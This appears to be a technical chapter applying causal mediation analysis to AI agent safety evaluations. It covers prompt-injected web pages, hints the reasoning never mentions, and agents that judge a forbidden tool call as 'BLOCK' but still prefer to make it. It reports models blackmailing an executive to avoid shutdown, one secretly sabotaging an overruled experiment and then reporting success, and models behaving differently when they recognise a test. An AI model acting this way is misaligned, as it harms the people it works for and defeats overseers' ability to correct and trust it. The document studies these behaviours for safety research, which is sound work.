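The controlled direct effect is 0.10 here, whether the plan is fixed as risky or not risky. There is no corresponding controlled indirect effect, because fixing the plan at any value would not remove the direct effect.

The *natural direct effect* also changes the page, but leaves each run with the plan it would have had with the neutral page. The *natural indirect effect* keeps the neutral page and gives each run the plan it would have had with the suspect page:

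$$NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] - E[Y(0, M(0))] = (0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.2) - 0.16 = 0.10$$

$$NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] - E[Y(0, M(0))] = (0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.1) - 0.16 = 0.18$$

Controlled and natural effects suit different decisions. If a safeguard stopped the page from influencing the plan, harm with the suspect page would fall from 44% to 26%. If the safeguard blocked every risky plan, harm would fall further, to 20%, because the agent sometimes makes risky plans even with the neutral page. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients treat them with aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. A manufacturer that wants to stop the drug from causing headaches needs the natural direct effect, since patients will still take aspirin for other headaches.

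The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect of 0.28 only because the page adds 10 points of harm with or without a risky plan. If harm with both the suspect page and a risky plan were 70% instead of 50%, the total effect would be 0.44, the natural direct effect 0.14 and the natural indirect effect 0.18. The remaining 0.12 is extra harm that occurs only when the page and the plan are both present. Analysts can include it in the indirect effect by measuring that effect with the suspect page in place, which gives $0.60 - 0.30 = 0.30$, but they should report that they did so.

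### Why randomising the page is not enough

The natural effects depend on outcomes such as $Y(1, M(0))$, which combines the suspect page with the plan the agent would have made after the neutral one. *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* (Imai, Keele and Tingley, 2010) points out that nobody can observe this outcome for any unit. The calculation above took the missing harm rates from the table, which works only if continuations with and without a risky plan were otherwise alike. That is not guaranteed, because the evaluator randomised the page but not the plan.

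In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, Robins and Greenland (1992) showed that adjusting for the intermediate variable, then the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can bias the estimate. They also showed that randomising the cause does not by itself separate direct from indirect effects, even in a crossover trial, where each person receives both treatments in turn.

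*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) discusses an experiment in which 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public-order report gave more weight to public order and were somewhat less tolerant of the Klan, although the difference in tolerance could be due to chance. These results do not establish that concern for order reduced tolerance, because the researchers could assign only the report and not how concerned each student was. Conservative students, for example, may have been both more concerned about order and more sympathetic to the Klan, whichever report they saw.

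Imai and colleagues call the condition that rules this out *sequential ignorability*. The cause must be as good as random given what the analyst knows from before it, and the mediator must then be as good as random given the cause and that same earlier information. A medical paper, *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?*, lists four similar conditions, which for the web page would be:

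- nothing unmeasured affects both which page the agent sees and harm
- nothing unmeasured affects both which page the agent sees and the plan
- nothing unmeasured affects both the plan and harm
- the page does not itself change anything that affects both the plan and harm.

Choosing the page at random guarantees the first two conditions. Restoring a single prefix helps with the third, because the continuations share the same history up to the page. The last condition depends on what happens between the page and the plan. In the medical paper, it fails for the heart's initial rhythm, because responders record the rhythm after a bystander has started chest compressions, and the compressions may already have changed it.

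### Why long runs are harder

Suppose the suspect page sometimes leads the agent to search a server and find an administrator's password before writing its plan. Having the password makes a risky plan more likely and makes a given plan more likely to cause harm.

```
            ┌───────────────────┐
            │                   ↓
page ──→ password ──→ plan ──→ harm
 │                     ↑        ↑
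 └─────────────────────┴────────┘
```

Measuring the natural direct effect requires a run with the suspect page and everything that follows from it except the plan, so the agent may have found the password. But the plan has to be the one the agent would have made with the neutral page, when it might not have found the password. The agent would then have to both find and not find the password in the same run. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) describes this as an ambiguity about whether the direct effect starts before or after the intermediate variable.

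Statisticians call a variable like the password a *recanting witness*. According to *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014), Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that a recanting witness makes the average natural effects impossible to identify in most settings. Recording the password in the log does not help. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) notes that even a well-controlled randomised experiment cannot rule out such a variable.

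*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) points out that an earlier mediator plays this role for a later one. In an agent run, a page that arrives at step 3 can change every later step, and steps 4 through 19 can each affect both a plan at step 20 and the final harm. An analyst can reduce the problem by choosing a mediator that comes immediately after the cause.

Another option is to change the question. *Interventional effects* replace the plan that this particular run would have had with a plan drawn at random. *Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference* (2023) describes the procedure as setting the cause to one value and drawing the mediator from its distribution under the other. If $G_t$ is a random draw from the plans that agents make with page $t$, then

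$$\text{direct} = E[Y(1, G_0)] - E[Y(0, G_0)], \qquad \text{indirect} = E[Y(1, G_1)] - E[Y(1, G_0)]$$

Interventional effects avoid combining two incompatible worlds in one unit, which Naimi et al. (2014) identify as a main source of dispute about natural effects. An analyst who has recorded the password can estimate them as long as nothing unrecorded affects both the plan and harm.

However, the interventional effects may not add up to the total effect. Suppose the agent finds the password in half of the runs with the suspect page and never with the neutral page. It makes a risky plan in 90% of runs with the password and 10% without it. Harm follows in 80% of runs with both the password and a risky plan, and in no others. The harm rate is then $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 36\%$ with the suspect page and zero with the neutral page.

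| Plan given to runs with the suspect page | Share of risky plans | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 50% | 36% |
| Drawn from runs with the suspect page | 50% | 20% |
| Drawn from runs with the neutral page | 10% | 4% |

The direct effect is 4 points and the indirect effect is 16, so they add up to 20 points instead of 36. The agent makes most of its risky plans when it has the password that makes them work, and a random draw removes that link between plan and password. *Proximal Reconciliation of Conflicting Trials with Unmeasured Unblinding* (2026) derives the general version of this result.

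If the analyst only needs to know whether watching both the password and the plan would be enough, it is simpler to treat them as one mediator, through which all 36 points pass.

### Transplanting text from one run to another

In most fields, the mixed condition remains hypothetical. Pearl notes that it would require testing the same people with and without the treatment, which is rarely feasible. An agent evaluator can restore the same prefix as often as needed, and can also take a plan the agent wrote after seeing one page and insert it into a context that contains the other page.

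In the first example, this gives four conditions:

| Page in the context | Page the agent saw when it wrote the plan | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | Suspect | 44% |
| Suspect | Neutral | 26% |
| Neutral | Suspect | 34% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 16% |

The evaluator should transplant a plan in all four conditions, including the two where the pages match, so that the transplant cannot explain a difference between them. With 500 continuations in each condition, the 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 15 points for the direct effect and 13 to 23 points for the indirect effect. If the plan comes immediately after the page and the later random draws are independent of the plan, the natural and interventional effects are the same on average, so the evaluator can use any plan drawn from the right condition.

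The plans need to come from the same prefix. Suppose the page raises the share of risky plans from 0% to 100% on half of the prompts, but the plan has no effect on harm there. On the other half, a risky plan raises the rate of harm from 10% to 50%, but half of the plans are risky with or without the page. The page doesn't affect harm through the plan on any prompt, yet mixing plans across all the prompts would produce an indirect effect of 10 percentage points.

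A transplanted plan may also contain information about the suspect page. If the agent wrote "the page says approval is no longer required, so I will deploy now", inserting that plan after the neutral page also gives the agent the suspect page's claim about approval. The evaluator must decide in advance whether such information counts as part of the plan.

Finally, the agent may treat a transplanted plan differently from one it has just written. Imai and colleagues note that the usual definitions assume the outcome depends only on the mediator's value, not on whether that value arose naturally or was assigned. In the blackmail experiments of Macar and colleagues, sentences inserted from the same model's other reasoning traces had no visible effect on the following text 27.6% of the time, compared with 11.4% for on-policy sentences. If an agent ignores a transplanted plan and writes a new one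 based on the page in front of it, part of the indirect effect will look like a direct effect.

### A hint that the reasoning never mentions

Macar and colleagues also used transplants to study how a hint affects a model's answer when the model never mentions the hint. They tested a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. The model answered each question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)."

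The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the chain after every sentence, placed the part before the cut under the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each cut. This is the mixed condition again, because the prompt no longer contains the hint but the reasoning still carries part of its influence.

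The longer the transplanted part, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, and call this "nudged reasoning". In the full set of chains, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained the hint.

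Some rise in the hinted answer was inevitable, because the researchers selected chains that ended in it. Suppose the model chooses (B) 20% of the time without a hint. Any chain that ends in (B), whether or not a hint produced it, will lead to (B) about 20% of the time when cut at the very beginning and usually close to 100% of the time when cut at the end. The informative finding is that the rise is gradual. Transplanting unhinted chains that happened to end in (B) would show whether a gradual rise is specific to hints. Estimating the average indirect effect would require a random sample of hinted chains, including those that ended in other answers.

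The finding about "Wait" doesn't have this problem, because it compares all the chains written with a hint to all those written without one, and the researchers assigned which chains got the hint. The lesson for safety analysts is that deleting a misleading tool result from an agent's context may not undo its influence if the reasoning it produced stays there.

### Pinning the later steps

An analyst can also look for the direct effect of one of the agent's own steps. Mahale proposes redrawing that step and *pinning* every later step to the action it took in the original run:

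$$DE(k) = E[Y \mid do(a_k = a'_k),\ \text{later actions as in the original run}] - y_{\text{original}}$$

Here $a'_k$ is the redrawn action. The *mediated effect* is the part of the total effect that passes through later steps. It equals the total effect, measured with the later random numbers fixed, minus this direct effect.

In Mahale's artificial chain, where a tool call usually copies an earlier retrieval, redrawing the retrieval changed the score by −0.50 in the run described earlier. When the tool call was held fixed, the score changed by only −0.25, so the other −0.25 passed through the tool call. In the runs where the tool call reverses the retrieval and the total effect is zero, holding the tool call fixed still shows a direct effect with a size of 0.25.

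As with Shapley values, a step kept from the original run may make no sense once an earlier step has changed. Mahale measures this problem by the probability that the agent would take the pinned action after the redrawn one. In the artificial chain, this probability is about 90% when the redraw leaves the retrieval unchanged and about 10% when it changes the retrieval. The average is about 50% however closely the tool call follows the retrieval, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

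Mahale therefore recommends reporting the direct and mediated effects separately. The direct effect depends on the cases where the retrieval changed. If the pinned action is implausible in those cases, Mahale treats the mediated effect as bounded, not exact.

### When the two routes work against each other

Researchers often summarise a mediation analysis by the share of the total effect that passes through the mediator. In the web page example, this share is $0.18 / 0.28 \approx 64\%$. The share is misleading when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, a case called *inconsistent mediation*. In Pearl's example, a contraceptive pill may directly cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves cause clots.

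Mahale shows what can happen to the share by changing one sign in the artificial chain, so that the retrieval raises the score and the tool call lowers it:

$$y = 0.2\,a_1 - 0.8\,a_3$$

In the original run, the retrieval $a_1$ and the tool call $a_3$ are both 1, so the score is −0.6. Redrawing the retrieval and letting the tool call copy the result gives an expected score of −0.3, so the total effect is +0.30. Redrawing the retrieval while holding the tool call at 1 gives an expected score of −0.7, so the direct effect is −0.10. The mediated effect is the difference between the total and direct effects, +0.40, or $0.40 / 0.30 = 4/3$ of the total.

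A share of 133% makes no sense as a proportion. A step with that share would also rank above one whose whole effect passes through later steps, which has a share of only 100%. Mahale planned a statistic based on this share before noticing the problem, and now leaves the share undefined unless the direct effect has the same sign as the total effect and is no larger. Mahale also reports how many steps this rule excludes.

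Opposing effects are plausible in any agent system that includes checks. In Mahale's example, a retrieved document supports approving an application but also causes a later verification step to raise a flag. Similarly, a warning might directly cut the rate of harm by 10 percentage points but raise it by 9 points by prompting the agent to look for a workaround. The total reduction would be only 1 point, so an evaluator might discard the warning as useless. Reporting both effects in percentage points would show that the warning could work well if the developer closed the workaround.

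### Runs that quickly become different

Pinning and transplanting both require two versions of a run to stay similar enough for a piece of one to fit into the other. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, found that web agent runs can fail this requirement after a single step. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on live websites and gave it a list of the available actions at each step. Of the model's 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list, and the researchers called these hallucinations.

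Aghzal and colleagues wanted pairs of runs that differed only in whether they contained a hallucination. They took steps where the model had chosen a valid action, removed that action from the list of available actions and ran the model again. Only 38% of these removals produced a hallucination. At the next step, the two runs in a pair chose the same action just 28.1% of the time, and the pages they had reached had a word overlap (Jaccard index) of 0.52. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that analysts cannot meaningfully swap the model's internal states between such runs after that point.

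Removing the chosen action forces the agent to do something else, so it is a more disruptive edit than adding a line to a tool result. Live websites also change, and even two unedited runs might diverge. Even so, an analyst should check how similar the runs still are before transplanting a plan from several steps later.

Agents can also get the same information by more than one route. When Aghzal and colleagues corrupted the model's internal representation of the action list, its choice often changed if the chosen element appeared only in that list. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element earlier and could recover the choice from its history. Blocking one route may therefore have little effect even if the agent normally uses it.

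### A safety judgement that does not control the action

Developers sometimes ask an agent to judge whether an action is safe before taking it. This assumes that the judgement mediates between recognising a danger and avoiding it. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) tested this assumption in three open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. Each model saw descriptions of workplace tasks in which the policy forbade a tool call that was technically possible. In one version of the prompt, the model judged the call as "ALLOW" or "BLOCK", and in another it chose among several calls.

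In 16 of 60 test scenarios, Qwen correctly judged that the call should be blocked but still preferred the call when asked to act. Mistral did the same in 35 scenarios and Gemma in all 60.

The researchers then altered the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. They found a change that reliably pushed the judgement towards "BLOCK" and measured its effect on the preference for the forbidden call. The effect was only 1.0% to 3.6% as large as that of an equally strong change designed to alter the preference itself, and in Gemma it went slightly in the wrong direction. Some gap is unsurprising, since only the second change was designed to alter the preference. In a stricter test, a written judgement of "BLOCK" came before the model's choice of action. With that word held fixed, changing the internal state behind it had no clearly greater effect on the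 action than a random change of the same size. This is essentially the controlled direct effect of the internal state on the action, with the written judgement as the mediator, and it was close to zero.

Changing the written judgement in the prompt from "ALLOW" to "BLOCK" moved the preference score away from the forbidden call by 0.10 to 0.15 in the three models. Changing the internal state in the same experiment moved the score by about 0.01 at most.

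In another experiment with Mistral, the researchers swapped internal states between permitted and forbidden versions of each scenario, for a total of 120 swaps. The action score shifted by about 0.13 in the 10 cases where the swap changed the written judgement, and barely moved in the others. Sorting the swaps by whether the judgement changed is post hoc stratification, and 10 cases is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the effect of writing "BLOCK" directly.

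Together, these experiments suggest that a model's judgement affects its action mainly once the judgement is in the text that the model reads. They measured preferences among listed tool calls, so they do not show how often a written judgement would stop a real agent. The replays of Mythos 5 are a reason for caution, because evidence that the target was real changed what the model wrote about the target far more than what the model did. A developer who adds a self-check to an agent can test it by replacing the agent's verdict with the opposite one, leaving the rest of the context unchanged, and seeing whether the action changes.

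## A case compared across methods: does recognising a test change behaviour?

Developers run safety tests to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, and the prediction fails if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. A model may or may not mention it in its written reasoning. To find out whether it changes behaviour, researchers have grouped runs, edited models' reasoning and altered models' activations. Their results differ, partly because the methods estimate different things.

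### Blackmail in runs that the model called real

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) presented the blackmail scenario described earlier, in which an executive plans to shut down an email assistant. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, according to Fortune (2025). In another version, Anthropic added an instruction to consider whether the scenario was a test. Opus 4 then blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was a test.

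In the passage quoted in Simon Willison's commentary on *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 "would blackmail far more when it stated" that the deployment was real. Anthropic described this gap there without saying that the belief caused it.

The runs shared a scenario, so the gap can't come from differences between prompts, but it can come from differences that arose after the prompt. Anthropic acknowledged that its emails put many important facts next to each other, which might have drawn the model towards using all of them. If Opus 4 noticed this placement early in some runs, it might have both called the scenario a test and looked for a less obvious response than blackmail. Or the decision may have come first. A model that already leans towards making a threat has a reason to write that the situation is real, because a threat would otherwise be pointless.

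The statement may also convey more than a belief about what is real. For example, "This is a test of whether I would blackmail someone" shows the model which answer the testers hope for.

A hidden cause would have to be strong to produce the whole gap, because the risk ratio is 8.5, which gives an E-value of about 16. An early lean towards making a threat could be that strong. Suppose Opus 4 blackmails in 60% of runs where it has this lean and 3% of the others, regardless of what it says about testing. The observed rates would follow if it leaned that way in 91% of the runs it called real and 6% of those it called a test. We would expect such a close match between lean and statement if the model chose the statement to fit the lean.

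Both rates are also far below 96%. If the two versions were otherwise alike, the instruction to consider the question probably reduced blackmail by itself. It may also have produced most of the statements. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most open-weight models almost never stated awareness in scenarios of this kind, and that removing such instructions from the system prompt eliminated awareness even in capable models.

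### A newer model with almost no gap

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. If a model never blackmails, an analyst has no difference in blackmail rates to explain. A rate near zero also doesn't show whether the model has improved or has learned to recognise a famous test.

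Lynch and colleagues therefore looked for new failures. In one scenario, an agent at an AI lab has objected to an experiment and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, for example by replacing the required data with zeros and then reporting success. In 12 of the 20 runs, it mentioned that the scenario might be a test.

Covert sabotage occurred in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and 4 of the other 8 (50%). This difference has the opposite sign to the one for Opus 4, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −36 to +53 percentage points. Lynch and colleagues call the split weak evidence either way and don't claim that awareness caused the sabotage. They find it striking that the model that most often suspected a test also sabotaged covertly most often. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 sabotaged covertly, in one run of 20. However, the models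 differ in far more than awareness.

### Putting the statement in and taking it out

Editing the reasoning removes the problem of an early lean, because the researcher decides whether the statement appears. Schoen and colleagues (2025) removed or inserted test-aware reasoning and measured covert actions, which a model hides from the people overseeing it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as showing that such edits change the rate of covert actions. Unlike the split for Opus 4, this is evidence that the written reasoning has a causal effect.

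Removal estimates the effect of a statement about being tested in runs where the model wrote one, while insertion estimates the effect in runs where it didn't. Suppose a model mentions a test in 50 of 1,000 runs and refuses a harmful request in 45 of those 50. If it would refuse in only 40 of them without the statement, removal lowers the refusal rate by 10 percentage points in those runs but by only half a point overall. Neither figure predicts the effect of inserting the statement into the other 950 runs, where the model had seen less reason to suspect a test.

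Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much a model's statements that it is being tested affect its behaviour. In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, Aranguri and Bloom examined about 19 safety benchmarks. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, a follow-up by other researchers, gives Aranguri and Bloom's main figures: models stated awareness in about 3% to 6% of runs, and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those runs. Aranguri and Bloom also manipulated the reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5, on the Fortress benchmark and found a causal effect on refusals. In the other study, Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted or removed test-aware sentences partway through the reasoning of open-weight models, according to Jonnalagadda (2026). Donnelly and colleagues summarise the effects on the models' answers as small at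 most.

The difference of 3 to 18 points comes from grouping runs, and the OLMo follow-up explains why it could be too large. The prompts that make a model suspect a test are often blatantly harmful ones that it would refuse anyway. The follow-up therefore compares runs of the same Fortress question with and without stated awareness. The difference in refusals between these runs varied a lot during training, with a noisy upward trend in the final stage of reinforcement learning. An early lean towards refusal within a run could still confound this comparison.

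Even if the whole difference were causal, removing every statement would lower the benchmark's overall refusal rate by at most about 1.1 points ($0.06 \times 18$). Small average effects in one study are therefore compatible with a real inflation of safety scores in another.

The causal results needn't conflict either, unless someone generalises one of them to all reasoning models. A result for one model on one benchmark can easily differ from results for other models on other tasks. Fortress prompts are relatively realistic and rich in context, and a model that is undecided about a request has more room to change its answer than one that refuses nearly every time. The difference isn't between open and closed models, since Kimi K2.5 is also open-weight.

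The content of the inserted sentence could matter as well. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from remarks such as "the user is testing my boundaries". On Fortress, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 points more often after the remarks about ability. This too is a comparison between groups of runs, and a model may describe a test as one of ability because it was already going to comply. But if the two kinds of remark have opposite effects on compliance, an experiment that mixes them could find an average effect near zero. An experiment could also find an effect near zero if it inserts handwritten, off-policy sentences that the model ignores.

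A direct comparison would apply the same edits to the same prompts in Kimi K2.5 and in the models Knecht and colleagues used. It would need on-policy sentences of each kind and a placebo sentence that doesn't mention testing.

### Recognition that leaves no words behind

Editing a model's written reasoning shows how the words affect its behaviour, but can miss effects of recognising a test that don't depend on those words. Montoya, Haskins and Adams demonstrate this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, using models trained to add type hints, a kind of code annotation, more often when the context looks like a test. They resampled the reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing. One model still used type hints 7.0 points more often in test-like contexts, and a smaller model used them 65.3 points more often.

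These figures resemble controlled direct effects of the context (see the section on direct effects), with the mediator, stated awareness, held at "absent". They show that behaviour can depend on a test-like context even when the model doesn't say it recognises a test. The researchers had trained this dependence in, so the figures don't show how common it is in ordinary models.

Stated awareness can fall while recognition improves. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of two versions of Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions. An analyst who grouped runs by these mentions would label many runs "unaware" in which the model had recognised the test without saying so. But asking afterwards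 may prompt a thought that the model didn't have during the run.

Researchers cannot yet reliably tell from a model's activations whether it has recognised a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and to keep any mention of testing out of its reasoning. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers under a neutral system prompt and 94.3% under a prompt stating that the interaction was an evaluation. They then tried to predict the sign from activations earlier in the run, using ten linear probes, each of which scores the activations along one direction, and two other families of methods. None worked consistently better than chance.

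Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in six ordinary open-weight models. Their probes could distinguish test prompts from real user prompts in every model, but the probes' scores barely predicted whether a model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for a random direction.

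### Why steering does not isolate recognition

*Activation steering* seems to avoid the problem of unstated awareness because it changes the model's internal state directly. Researchers record the activations for pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and average the differences. They then add the resulting vector to the model's activations while it works, or subtract it.

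Steering can greatly change what models write. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, steered QwQ-32B on requests from HarmBench. The model stated awareness of being tested in 22.9% of unsteered runs, 54.7% of runs steered towards awareness and none of the runs steered away from it. According to Donnelly and colleagues, this kind of steering also changed safety-relevant behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.

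If steering changes behaviour, the vector has an effect, but this doesn't show that it works by changing whether the model recognises a test, because the vector may change other things too.

```
steering ───→ recognition of a test ───→ refusal
    │                                       ↑
    └───→ other features, such as caution ──┘
```

Prompts about evaluators differ from prompts about users in more than one respect. Mentioning an evaluator may also evoke rules, grades and caution, and the average difference includes all of these. In Abdelnabi and Salem's experiments, steering Qwen3 towards awareness on HarmBench also raised the rate at which it treated the scenario as hypothetical, from 14.0% to 32.3%. Strong steering can also break a model. Heidari and colleagues got empty responses from Qwen3-32B at some steering strengths.

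In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered QwQ-32B away from evaluation awareness on the *AgentHarm* tasks. Refusals fell by 7.9 points, from 31.0% to 23.1%, but stated awareness fell by only 3.0 points, from 14.0% to 11.0%. Each run can lose only one refusal, so the loss of statements about testing can explain at most 3.0 points of the drop in refusals, unless steering removed statements from many runs and added them to others. If it did not, most of the drop must have another cause, which could be a change in unstated recognition or something unrelated to testing.

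### Suppressing the neurons behind the statements

Feng and colleagues tried to trace these routes by intervening on individual neurons. When a model's reasoning mentioned a test, they compared each neuron's activity in the sentences that mentioned it with its activity in the rest of the reasoning, then ranked the neurons by the size of the difference. During new runs, they fixed the top-ranked neurons at their average activity from the sentences that didn't mention a test.

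Fixing 5,000 neurons, about 0.3% of those considered, nearly eliminated stated awareness. Its rate fell from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4% across QwQ-32B and three versions of OLMo 3. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had little effect, and accuracy on general benchmarks didn't clearly decline.

Refusals fell too, but not in proportion to stated awareness. On *AgentHarm*, fixing 1,000 neurons in QwQ-32B greatly reduced stated awareness but left refusals close to their original rate. Fixing more neurons barely changed stated awareness, which was already near zero, but refusals kept falling.

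Refusals also fell on questions where the model never mentioned a test. Feng and colleagues selected questions from SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, on which QwQ-32B hadn't mentioned a test either with or without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 neurons reduced refusals on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, compared with 54.5% when the neurons were chosen at random. Selecting questions by what the model wrote is post hoc stratification, as the researchers recognise. It probably did little harm here, because they selected almost entirely on the unaltered runs and dropped only 4 of 1,212 questions because of what happened under the intervention.

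Feng and colleagues then looked for a more direct connection between these neurons and refusal. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's activations can largely control whether it refuses. They estimated such a direction for each layer of QwQ-32B and repeated the intervention while leaving the neurons' combined output along it unchanged. Stated awareness stayed suppressed, but about half of the lost refusals came back.

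Feng and colleagues ran the same 440 SorryBench questions three times each under three conditions: no intervention, neurons fixed, and neurons fixed with the refusal component preserved. The difference between the last two conditions is the part of the fall due to the refusal component. They split the rest of the fall by whether the unaltered run had mentioned a test.

| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusals | Stated text | Unstated awareness and other internal changes | Refusal component |
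|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% | 39% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% | 39% | 57% |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% | 47% | 48% |

All three intervals for the stated text include zero. But its share is small partly because statements were rare, appearing in 108 of the 1,320 unaltered runs (8%). The average fall per run is more informative. With 10,000 neurons fixed and the refusal component preserved, the table implies that refusals fell by about 3 points in the runs that had mentioned a test and about 2 points in the others. With 20,000 fixed, they fell by about 6 and 5 points. Having a statement to remove therefore made little difference, which supports the researchers' conclusion better than the 4% to 10% share does.

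The division doesn't account for ordinary variation between runs. QwQ-32B had refused in 93.5% of the 108 runs that mentioned a test. A fresh run of the same question might not mention a test, and might be less likely to refuse, even with the neurons left unchanged. Some of the fall in refusals credited to the stated text may therefore be ordinary variation. Correcting for this would make the text's share even smaller and the share for unstated awareness and other changes larger, so the 39% to 47% isn't the firm upper limit on unstated awareness that Feng and colleagues take it to be. Rerunning the questions with nothing changed would show the size of the error.

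The refusal component is harder to interpret. If the neurons become active because the model recognises a test, and their activity makes it more likely to refuse, then this half of the fall is an effect of recognition. If they respond to anything suspicious about a request, then suppressing them makes the model less wary in general, and the link with testing is incidental. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method may select neurons with several functions. Their results are compatible with recognition accounting for nearly all of the fall in refusals or only a small part of it.

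### Recognition and motive

Even an accurate estimate of how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour would not explain why the behaviour changes. When a model behaves better under observation, researchers often suspect it of *scheming*, or deliberately hiding its real goals. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model may instead be trying to give researchers the results they seem to want.

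Baek and colleagues argue, among other things, that models still misbehave when they recognise a test, which a schemer would avoid. Although the researchers told the models in the system prompt that the users were real, the models classified 15% to 55% of interactions as evaluations. Text written in the style of an AI researcher raised that rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. But a schemer could still misbehave in the 45% to 85% of interactions that the models didn't recognise as tests. Baek and colleagues add that a schemer might not act on every suspicion. Their steering experiments did not separate the two motives.

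The same figures show that, like an edited tool result, a prompt that calls an interaction real doesn't directly set what the model believes.

### What each method estimated

The edits by Schoen and colleagues and by Aranguri and Bloom show that written reasoning about a test changes behaviour in some models. Nobody has yet measured the effect of recognition itself, because every available method either changes only the written reasoning or changes other things along with the recognition.

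| Method and study | What the comparison estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping by stated belief: Claude Opus 4, blackmail | How well the statement predicts blackmail | 55.1% if "real", 6.5% if "a test" |
| Grouping by stated awareness: Gemini 3.1 Pro, sabotage (Lynch and colleagues) | How well the statement predicts covert sabotage | 7 of 12 runs with it, 4 of 8 without |
| Grouping across safety benchmarks: Aranguri and Bloom | How well the statement predicts refusal, including differences between prompts | 3 to 18 points more refusals |
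| Editing the reasoning: Schoen and colleagues | Effect of the written text on covert actions | The rate changed |
| Editing the reasoning: Aranguri and Bloom, Kimi K2.5 on Fortress | Effect of the written text on refusals | A causal effect |
| Editing the reasoning: Knecht and colleagues, open-weight models | Effect of the written text on answers | Small at most |
| Resampling until no mention remains: Montoya and colleagues | Effect of a test-like context that bypasses the text, in specially trained models | 7.0 and 65.3 points |
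| Steering away from awareness: Feng and colleagues, QwQ-32B on *AgentHarm* | Total effect of the vector by every route | 7.9 points fewer refusals |
| Fixing neurons: Feng and colleagues, QwQ-32B on SorryBench | Total effect of the neurons, divided by route | 3.1 to 9.3 points fewer refusals, with 4% to 10% of the fall through the text and about half through the refusal component |

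## Checking and reporting a causal claim about agent runs

An experiment with a clear question, a randomised edit and a good placebo can still give the wrong answer. The remaining errors come from how analysts count, grade and replay runs, and how they choose which results to report.

### How much information 1,000 runs contain

Runs of the same prompt tend to end the same way, so another run of an old prompt usually adds less information than a run of a new one. The *intraclass correlation*, $\rho$, is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between prompts. It is 0 if the prompt makes no difference and 1 if every run of a prompt ends the same way. With $m$ runs of each prompt, clustering multiplies the variance of the overall harm rate by the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's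 work on surveys in 1965:

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

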